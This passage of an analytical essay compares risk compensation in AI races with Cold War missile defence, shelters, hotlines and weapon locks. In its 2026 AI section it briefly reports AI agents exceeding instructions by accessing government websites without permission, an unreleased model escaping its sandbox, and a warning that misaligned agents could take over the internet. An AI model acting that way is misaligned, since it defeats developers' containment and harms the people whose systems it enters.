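Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the race would do a state 30 units of harm, and that a disaster would do 50 at home and another 50 in countries outside the race. The state's enmity is 0.3 (30/100) if it counts everyone and 0.6 (30/50) if it ignores outsiders. Now suppose the outside countries find a way to halve the harm they would suffer. The table uses the same settings as before, with a 22% chance of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version. Each racing state gives foreign lives the same weight as the other does.

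| Weight on foreign lives | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after | Expected foreign harm before | Expected foreign harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 24% | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 10% | 1.9 | 2.5 |

If the racers are indifferent to outsiders, the outsiders keep the whole benefit of protection, as Gentzel's argument predicts. They keep it even if the racers care a little, because a small change in the stakes does not change anyone's choice. If the racers count outsiders fully, protection leaves the outsiders worse off, because each state's boldness encourages the other's. In the crisis model, bolder behavior by such leaders cancelled most of the benefit, but not all of it. With protection in place, outsiders are still much safer when the racers care about them (2.5) than when the racers are indifferent (5.9).

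For some technologies, it might be possible to protect only people outside the race. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen cyberweapons from the US government and used them against people around the world. A neutral country could make its hospital computers harder to attack. But if the racing states use the same software, the fixes would protect them too, and might lead their rivals to develop new weapons.

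The worst AI disasters leave even less room for this approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a group of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That would affect everyone, so anything that limited the damage would also protect the developers and their governments, giving them a reason to take more risk.

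### How states have behaved in technology races

The best-known case is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculation behind this concern was flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb helps to explain why the United States took the project on, but not why it went ahead with the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. By then the programme no longer depended on that fear to keep going, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

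Governments have accepted such risks in less famous cases too. Stafford and colleagues report that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly to new aircraft. President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an unintended war more likely. He kept the decision secret, which suggests he was trying to improve his chances of winning a war more than to deter one. These cases show states sacrificing safety for performance, but they do not show a rival exploiting another state's caution.

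Concern for prestige can also make states fear losing a race, even when little military advantage is at stake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work on the role of prestige in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on possible parallels with AI.

Competition over AI chips is more recent. In 2022 the United States subsidised chip factories at home and tightened limits on exports to China, while China invested heavily in its own production. China had begun investing before 2022, so its investment did not start as a response to these measures. The American measures were also meant to win the race rather than to make it safer. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify. Neither government has yet slowed its own AI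 development for safety's sake in a way that would clearly test whether the other would take advantage.

### What AI developers did in 2026

Some companies have slowed down or proposed to, but they are an imperfect substitute for states because they compete for customers and investors under laws that governments can change. A rival's behaviour counts as a response only if the rival would have acted differently without the measure.

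In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This removed a restraint, so it is not evidence of how rivals respond when a company restrains itself. It is consistent with the models, in which a promise to stop puts whoever makes it at a disadvantage if others carry on. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

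In September Amodei called for slower progress but committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the pace would have to wait for agreement among companies and then among governments. Anthropic was thus prepared to act alone where doing so would not slow it much. The company has also published figures on how much of its own research and development AI now does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it would expect these figures to change if developers coordinated.

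*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably to Amodei's plan. Altman's reaction is not good evidence that Amodei changed his mind, because *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported a day or two before Amodei's essay appeared that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead has a commercial reason to favour a general slowdown, whatever its other motives.

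OpenAI then provided something closer to a test when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and delayed a new model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont 2026) reports that the pause followed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. OpenAI had already paused some training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

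OpenAI paused because of its own accidents, not because of anything a rival had done. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though they were arguing for shared rules at the time and had a reason to stress the cost. Eleven days is also too short to reveal much about how rivals respond. A rival could not have planned and trained a new model in that time, and one already working as fast as it could could not have sped up. A year-long pause would be a far better test, but it would also be far more expensive.

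The clearest response of 2026 was an exchange of information between OpenAI and Anthropic. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes him admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes this as "responding in kind".

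Here a rival matched a sacrifice and said why, instead of exploiting it. But Kaplan and Pachocki had both signed the July statement, so they already wanted to cooperate, and sharing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. It is less clear whether the exchange makes the race safer, because companies that learn they are close may cut corners, especially if they think a small lead will be enough to win.

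On 30 November, between the two publications, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, as a way to preserve human control. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

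This plan builds risk compensation into the rules, since companies are allowed to build something more powerful each time safety improves. It could still be much better than an unregulated race, in which companies need no safeguards to move ahead. But total risk would fall only if the safeguards required at each limit reduced the danger by more than the extra capability increased it.

Kaplan replies that companies would adapt to such a limit. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their first-stage results were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain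 coming from reinforcement learning.

A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also look for better training methods to use once the limit rose. Both would be competitive responses, although for now they are predictions. A company could respond in either way and still follow the letter of the agreement, much as a state might respond to a cap on missile numbers by making each missile more accurate.

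## The record of missile defence

Missile defence protects a state's own cities, forces and leaders. If rival leaders respond to measures that change the harms that matter to them, they should respond to missile defence. We can check this using declassified memos and Soviet archives, as long as we separate what a rival said from what it built, and ask when it decided to build and what other reasons it had.

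### Soviet defences and the American multiple-warhead missile

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, forecast that it would have 96 launchers, and possibly 128, by 1970 or 1971. A second network, which the Americans called Tallinn, ran across the north-western approaches to the country. US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it was meant to stop bombers or missiles. McNamara told Johnson that the United States had to plan as if the Soviet Union would defend its major cities by the early 1970s.

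The United States planned to respond with the *MIRV*, a set of warheads carried on one missile, each able to hit a different target. Each new Minuteman III missile would carry three. McNamara had proposed this a year earlier in case the Soviet Union built a full-scale defence and put MIRVs on its own large missiles. So the United States chose its response before the Moscow system was working and before US officials knew what the Tallinn system was for.

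The Soviet defence turned out to be much smaller than McNamara had feared. Tallinn was an air-defence system, and the Soviet Union finished only 64 missile-defence launchers around Moscow. Unlike the missile forecasts that Wohlstetter studied, the forecast of Soviet missile defences was too high. The United States still began deploying MIRVs in 1970.

MIRVs had other attractions. They let one missile attack several targets, which was useful to the US Air Force whether or not the Soviet Union defended its cities, and they were cheaper than building more missiles. Fear of Soviet defences was a real reason for the programme, and the one McNamara gave Johnson, but the United States would probably have used the technology anyway.

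### McNamara's action-reaction argument

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to behave in the same way if the United States defended its own cities. In one government discussion, he imagined that the United States spent $10 billion on a heavy defence and the Soviet Union did nothing. If the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans would. He argued that Soviet planners would have to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans after an American first strike. The United States would then expand both its defences and its missiles, and the two countries would escalate for two decades.

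In June 1967 McNamara explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. McNamara made the argument in public in September, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records his phrase for it, the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon".

McNamara also gave figures in the *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that show how little a modest Soviet defence would have changed. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and he considered the damage from 400 of them enough for deterrence. A Soviet defence would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the weapons on alert to keep the damage below that level.

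The United States never built the heavy defence, so nobody tested the prediction directly. The Soviet Union expanded its missile force quickly anyway. In November 1965 US intelligence expected it to have 300 to 360 of its two newest types of intercontinental missile by mid-1968, and a year later the estimate was 450 to 540. The United States had not yet decided to deploy any missile defence, although it had been developing one openly since the 1950s. The large American lead in missiles had given Soviet leaders enough reason to build more.

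### The cost of stopping a warhead

McNamara's argument depends on how much each side has to pay to undo the other's work. Analysts call this the *cost-exchange ratio*:

ratio = cost of stopping one more warhead ÷ cost of adding it

If the ratio is well above 1, an attacker can cancel a defence for less than the defence cost.

The table uses invented figures. It assumes that an interceptor costs $100 million, a new missile $100 million, a warhead $20 million and a decoy $1 million. Each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, so a warhead has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting past five of them.

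| What the attacker adds | Attacker's cost | Interceptors needed | Defender's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warhead on a new missile | $120 million | 5 | $500 million | About 4 |
| A warhead on a missile with room to spare | $20 million | 5 | $500 million | 25 |
| The same warhead with four convincing decoys | $24 million | 25 | $2.5 billion | About 100 |

If each interceptor had a 90% chance of a hit, two would be enough and the middle ratio would fall to 10. But this calculation assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently. A decoy that diverts one interceptor will probably divert the next, so firing more may achieve less than calculated.

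The real figures from the 1960s also show lower costs for the attacker than for the defender. McNamara estimated that a full Soviet defence would cost $20 billion to $25 billion. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion on developing decoys and other aids for getting through such a defence. Adding the planned $2.9 billion for newer Minuteman missiles and $1.1 billion to develop Poseidon, a new submarine missile, brings the American total to about $5 billion. This total excludes the cost of buying the Poseidon missiles, but the United States would have spent some of the money on modernising its force anyway.

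A country can sometimes afford a defence that costs more than the warheads it is meant to stop. The United States is so much richer than North Korea that it could spend 25 times as much per warhead and still keep up, if the interceptors worked, but it could not have done this against the Soviet Union.

### The 1972 treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept Moscow's defences. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but shut those defences down in 1976, within months of completing them.

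McNamara's action-reaction argument helps to explain why the two countries signed the treaty, but limiting defences did not lead either country to give up MIRVs, which had been partly a response to them. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and the number of warheads on both sides grew rapidly. Once the United States had the weapons, its armed forces found targets for them, and the Soviet Union had a new reason to match them.

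### Star Wars and the Soviet reply

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways to shoot down Soviet missiles, including with lasers and other weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after a first strike.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry, to trace what the Soviet Union did next. In August 1983 it proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons. But both steps continued earlier Soviet policy, and the documents show that Soviet officials did not yet realise how large the American plan was.

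The big Soviet response came in July 1985, when the leadership approved two programmes to develop defences on the ground and in space. They were meant to give the country the technology for a layered defence by 1995, without committing it to deploy one. Podvig calls this the "symmetric" response because it imitated the American effort. Soviet experts had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still used SDI to win money for its projects, many of which were years old. The package also included civilian satellites and the Mir space station.

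At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Reagan deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked for a plan to defeat an American missile defence. The resulting "asymmetric" programmes, approved in 1987, relied mostly on proven technology and cost relatively little. Missiles would carry better decoys, burn their engines for a shorter time, and spin so that lasers could not heat one spot. The Soviets also studied giving their largest missile eight separate second stages, so that a space-based defence would face many targets soon after launch.

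| Soviet project | When it began | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Skif, a laser weapon in orbit | 1976, sped up in 1984–85 | A test craft failed to reach orbit in May 1987; work stopped by September |
| A-135, a new defence for Moscow | Approved in 1978 | Entered trial service in 1989 |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket fired from a fighter jet | 1984, two weeks after a US test of a similar weapon | The interceptor never flew |
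| Naryad-V, an anti-satellite weapon fired from the ground | 1985 | Flight tests by 1990 |
| Albatros, a long-range missile with a gliding warhead | 1987 | Flight tests by 1990 |

Only the last two look much like new responses to SDI. Kontakt was a response to a different American weapon, while Skif and A-135 predated Reagan's speech. The Soviet Union never deployed the 1987 countermeasures on its missiles, because they were contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. It was also partway through modernising its missile force, so new features would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s.

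SDI's supporters have argued that the cost of competing with it pushed the Soviet Union towards concessions and even collapse. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig finds instead that SDI made arms control harder. Soviet leaders dropped their demand for limits on it in 1987 because they were confident they could defeat it cheaply.

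Podvig has the better evidence for what Soviet officials planned. Defence industry archives are less useful for judging how much fear of American technology influenced Gorbachev's decision to reform the economy. But they show that the Soviet Union did respond competitively, that Soviet industry inflated the response, and that most of it could wait because the treaty was still in force.

### Russia's new weapons after 2002

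The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying it needed to defend itself against countries such as North Korea and Iran. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory from long-range missiles. In March 2018 President Putin presented new weapons that he said were Russia's answer to the withdrawal. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile; Avangard, a gliding warhead that can manoeuvre in flight; a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean.

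Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, accept that these weapons were a direct response to missile defence. The designs support this to some extent, because a torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile is an odd choice for a country whose ordinary missiles can already get through.

Avangard came from the same design bureau as Albatros and used the same basic idea, which Soviet officials had approved in 1987, so in a sense it was a late response to Reagan's missile defence programme. Russia also needed Sarmat to replace ageing Soviet missiles. Russia's defence industry wanted both weapons anyway, and Putin had a motive to blame the United States for them.

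Russia also did not respond by deploying more warheads. It kept cutting its deployed force for years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counted by the treaty's rules. Even at that limit, Russia had about 35 warheads for every American interceptor.

Rivals may have two reasons to respond to only 44 interceptors. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals react to what a defence might become, as well as to what it can do now. McNamara's planners reacted to the Soviet Tallinn system in the same way. The second reason is that a small defence might be able to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. In 1983, US intelligence judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their own defences against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation.

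### Explanations of China's build-up

China had more to fear from a small American defence than Russia did. In 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, each with one warhead. The United States later built 44 interceptors, which would have been enough to fire two at each of those missiles.

Yet China did not expand its nuclear arsenal quickly until much later. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile of warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 outside researchers found that China was building about 300 new missile silos. Anyone who attributes this growth to missile defence has to explain the delay of nearly two decades.

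This may be partly because China first improved its weapons without adding many. It put more missiles on trucks, where they are harder to find, and fitted some of its older missiles with several warheads each. In 2021 it tested a glide vehicle that travelled partway round the world in orbit before coming down. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, avoiding defences that face north, so missile defence is a convincing reason for that project.

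The silos better fit a fear of an American first strike. A country with that fear wants more targets than the attacker can destroy, even if the attacker has no defences. China may also want a large arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or because its leaders think a great power should have one. All these motives would produce more warheads, so we cannot tell from the number of warheads alone which matters most.

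Missile defence probably explains more about the kinds of weapons China has built than about how many it has. But fear of a first strike and concern about missile defence also reinforce one another, because the missiles in the silos that survived a strike would still have to get past American interceptors.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is also meant to stop cruise missiles, glide vehicles and drones. The order calls for better ways to destroy missiles before launch, which revives McNamara's worry that an attacker could strike first and then intercept the weakened retaliation.

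The cost of Golden Dome depends on what the United States builds. Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and take three years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system able to do what the order describes would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Buying the system would account for about $1 trillion of that, and about 70% of the purchase cost would be for interceptors in orbit.

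Guetlein's estimate covers only ten years. The Pentagon also refused to brief the CBO on its plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), so the two figures are for different systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that even the CBO's larger system, with several thousand satellites, would let some missiles through if Russia or China launched a big enough attack.

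Interceptors in orbit have a particularly poor cost-exchange ratio. They have to hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society finding that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. It also cites an American Enterprise Institute scenario in which up to 85,400 interceptors could cost $6 trillion, or about $70 million each. At that price, 1,600 interceptors would cost $112 billion. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from separate studies, but an attacker could build hundreds of missiles for that money.

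The advantage of stopping a missile early is that the interceptor destroys all its warheads at once. If the missile carries ten, the cost per warhead falls to about $11 billion. Adding warheads to existing missiles would not help them get past the satellites. An attacker would do better to launch many missiles together from one area, make their engines burn faster or shoot down the satellites.

In September 2026 Guetlein announced a narrower first goal. The programme would give priority to stopping an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "coercive decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, would use new technology such as lasers. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

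Even that may not happen on schedule. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Republican-led Senate committee cut most of the programme's requested funding in November. Guetlein had warned that the effort would probably end if it did not get the additional money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

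A defence that protects only leaders and command systems should alarm a rival less than one that protects cities. It helps a country retaliate but leaves its people exposed to retaliation, so in Jervis's terms it is closer to a hardened silo than to a shelter. But a rival that has read the president's order may take the first stage as a sign that the rest will follow.

### Russian and Chinese reactions

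In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising, but later that month a Kremlin spokesman said it was a matter for the United States to decide. Lamb and Grego expect both countries to add warheads and missiles and to develop weapons that can evade or destroy the defence. It is too early to tell whether Golden Dome has caused either country to do this, because their weapons programmes take many years and the order is less than two years old.

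China's test of a weapon in orbit in late October 2026 shows how hard such judgments are. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) reports that the weapon, launched several months earlier, was designed to attack other satellites. A space-based missile defence would be an obvious target for weapons of this kind. But *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) notes that it is unclear exactly what China tested.

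The United States acknowledged in September that it had weapons in orbit. China can hardly have designed its weapon in response, because it tested the weapon only a month later. Work on it may well have started before Golden Dome too, since China destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile in 2007 and the United States accused Russia of testing a weapon in orbit in 2020. China officially opposes an arms race in space. Its foreign ministry said after the test that it was promoting talks on a treaty to control weapons there, according to the Ukrainian outlet Vlasti (2026), which summarised an Associated Press report.

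### The end of New START and the Shenzhen meeting

The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is to put more warheads on existing missiles, and no treaty now limits this. New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to respect the limits for six months. The deal had no inspections or agreed definitions, and it would have ended in August even if both sides kept to it.

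Lewis expected the United States to send submarines back to sea with more warheads aboard, and Lamb and Grego think Russia could also add warheads quickly. Outsiders may struggle to connect any increase to Golden Dome, because both countries now have other reasons to add warheads, including uncertainty about how many the other has added. In 1987 the Soviet Union could plan countermeasures without building them because a treaty still restricted American defences. Russia has no such assurance today, though it can still watch the United States launch satellites and has time to respond before there are enough of them to matter.

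On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the outcome "woefully insufficient" and pointed out that in 2022 the same three countries, along with Britain and France, had gone further by endorsing the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

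### The case for a limited defence

McNamara opposed a heavy defence in 1966 but thought a small one might be worth having. A small defence costing about $4 billion could keep American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles below two million, and perhaps prevent any deaths if China had no more than 25. It could also stop an accidental launch and protect against "nuclear blackmail", a threat to fire one or a few missiles. These benefits did not depend on Soviet restraint. A country that adds warheads to overcome a defence does not make an accidental launch larger unless the missile launched by accident carries some of the new warheads.

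MIRVs have made that exception important. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, give the sizes of the attacks that a limited defence might now face:

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| One missile launched by accident | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| A limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce | 12 | 60 |
| An unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 |
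| A North Korean attack, possible soon | 20 | Several on each missile |

If five of the hypothetical interceptors described earlier were fired at each warhead, defending against a single missile carrying ten warheads would take 50 interceptors, more than the 44 the United States had in 2017. There would still be about a one in four chance that at least one warhead got through. Supporters of missile defence could reply that saving nine cities out of ten is well worth the money. They are right if the defence does not make such an attack more likely, but in Powell's model a partial defence can do so by drawing a state into more crises.

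Another argument is that a defence gives a country something to trade. After McNamara announced the thin defence in 1967, an expert at the RAND Corporation told Time magazine that the United States had been "missing a card" in its dealings with other powers. The Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, hoped the defence would lead to negotiations. Five years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, so his hope was reasonable.

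Missile defence has been less useful in negotiations since then. Reagan would not trade away SDI at Reykjavik, and a year later the Soviet Union no longer thought that limiting it was worth concessions. A defence programme helps in bargaining only if its owner is willing to give it up and the rival cannot counter it more cheaply on its own. Golden Dome has so far led to no negotiations with Russia or China.

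Supporters of missile defence also argue that rivals would have built their weapons anyway. They have a good case on the number of weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its missile force before the United States decided to deploy any defence, Russia cut its deployed warheads after 2002, and China waited many years to build up. The clearest effects of missile defence have been on the types of weapons that rivals developed: MIRVs, decoys, gliding warheads and anti-satellite weapons.

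That weakens the claim that defences always set off arms races. But it does not show that a defence against Russia or China would work, because an arsenal can overwhelm the interceptors whether or not it grew in response to them.

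## The record of civil defence, crisis hotlines and unilateral restraint

Shelters protect a country's own people, as missile defences do, so a rival that threatens those people has a reason to respond. A hotline or a lock on a warhead makes accidental war less likely but leaves both sides as able to retaliate as before. Scrapping weapons makes a state less threatening and may tempt a rival to take advantage. If rivals respond to how a measure affects them, they should respond quite differently to these three kinds of measure.

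### American shelters in 1961

On 25 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, mostly to find space for fallout shelters in existing buildings and stock it with food and water. These shelters keep out radioactive dust but cannot withstand a nearby explosion, so they would have saved few people in the cities that Soviet missiles threatened most.

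Khrushchev told a visiting American envoy, John McCloy, that Kennedy's speech amounted to a preliminary declaration of war. But Kennedy had also asked for more than $3 billion for the armed forces, which is enough to explain Khrushchev's anger. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September and exploded the most powerful bomb ever built in October. The speech does not seem to have prompted these tests. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that on 10 July, two weeks before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists about them.

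American enthusiasm soon faded. The administration asked for nearly $700 million for the following year, but Congress provided less than a fifth of it. Soviet planners therefore never had to decide how to respond to a large American shelter programme.

In October 1962, while considering an invasion of Cuba, Kennedy asked his civil defence chief, Steuart Pittman, what the government could do for people in cities within range of the Cuban missiles. Pittman could offer little at short notice. By asking, Kennedy was at least taking protection into account before a dangerous step, as the theory of risk compensation predicts. But better shelters might not have changed his mind, since he had plenty of other reasons not to invade.

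### The dispute over Soviet shelters

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a much larger civil defence programme than the United States, with bunkers for leaders, shelters for key workers and plans to evacuate cities. Some American analysts, including T. K. Jones of Boeing, argued that most of the Soviet population could survive a nuclear war, which might make Soviet leaders more willing to risk one.

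In its own assessment, published in 1978, the CIA estimated that with a week or more to evacuate, the Soviet Union could cut its casualties from over 100 million to the low tens of millions. With only a few hours' warning, civil defence would reduce casualties far less. The CIA did not believe that these preparations would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

That was a judgment about intentions, which the CIA could not observe, and in Powell's model such a large cut in casualties would make leaders somewhat bolder. But unlike missile defence, evacuation takes days and everyone can see it, so it would have given the other side warning. Emptying Moscow during a crisis would have prompted the United States to put its bombers on alert, and might have looked like preparation for a first strike.

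The United States did not build shelters to match the Soviet programme, and its civil defence budget stayed at roughly $100 million a year. Supporters of new missiles cited the Soviet programme to argue for them, and in 1980 President Carter approved a targeting policy that gave more weight to Soviet leaders and their command posts. The leaders' bunkers seem to have drawn a stronger military response than the public shelters, although American planners had other reasons to threaten Soviet leaders.

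### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments installed a direct teletype link. The link did not weaken either side's missiles, so neither had to build anything in response.

The Watch, a US military journal, describes how the United States used the hotline in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have taken as hostile. On 10 June, as that year's Arab-Israeli war was ending, Kosygin also used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria. President Johnson responded by sending American ships closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline helped each leader understand the other, and it may also have made it safer to apply pressure.

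Since 1988 the two countries have also run nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notices of missile launches and other routine messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue that the centres have proved useful, partly because they stayed open as other contacts dwindled, but accept that the centres' contribution is hard to measure.

A launch notice only helps if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the operators.

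The Soviet-American system inspired similar arrangements between India and Pakistan, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2025). On 10 May 2025 the two countries' directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop that month's fighting. The hotline helped end the clash, although it had existed for decades without preventing clashes from starting.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

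In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. These locks, called *permissive action links*, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. They guard against theft and disobedience, and no rival depended on either for its safety. American officials described the locks in public, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, and it eventually developed its own.

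Any compensation for the locks came from the United States itself. Loose control of the weapons had alarmed members of Congress, so the locks may have made it easier to keep sending more weapons to Europe. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there, though the government had planned much of this increase before the locks were introduced. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also said the air force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would lose no time in a war. The air force has disputed this.

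### False alarms in calm times and in crises

Better warning systems make a government less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate this danger with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of the things that would all have to go wrong. They assume that in calm times both satellites and radar must detect an attack before leaders consider launching, but in a crisis one of the two is enough. Leaders then have from almost no time to half an hour to decide, depending on where the missiles appear to come from.

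The model takes the chance of a crisis as given, so nobody in it becomes bolder when warning systems improve. If Nalebuff is right that leaders in a crisis hold out until they reach the same total risk, the model overstates the benefit of better warning systems.

How much this matters depends on when an accidental war is most likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance is 0.2% from calm times and 0.8% from crises, and that better sensors halve both, so the total falls from 1% to 0.5%. If leaders then press harder in crises until the risk from crises is back to 0.8%, the total falls only to 0.9%. Barrett and colleagues also consider the case where no leader would believe a warning of attack in calm times. All the danger would then come from crises, and leaders who pressed that much harder would cancel the whole benefit.

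### Promises to keep people in control

A newer worry is that AI might make or distort the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The White House (2024) announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 the need to keep that decision under human control. The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*.

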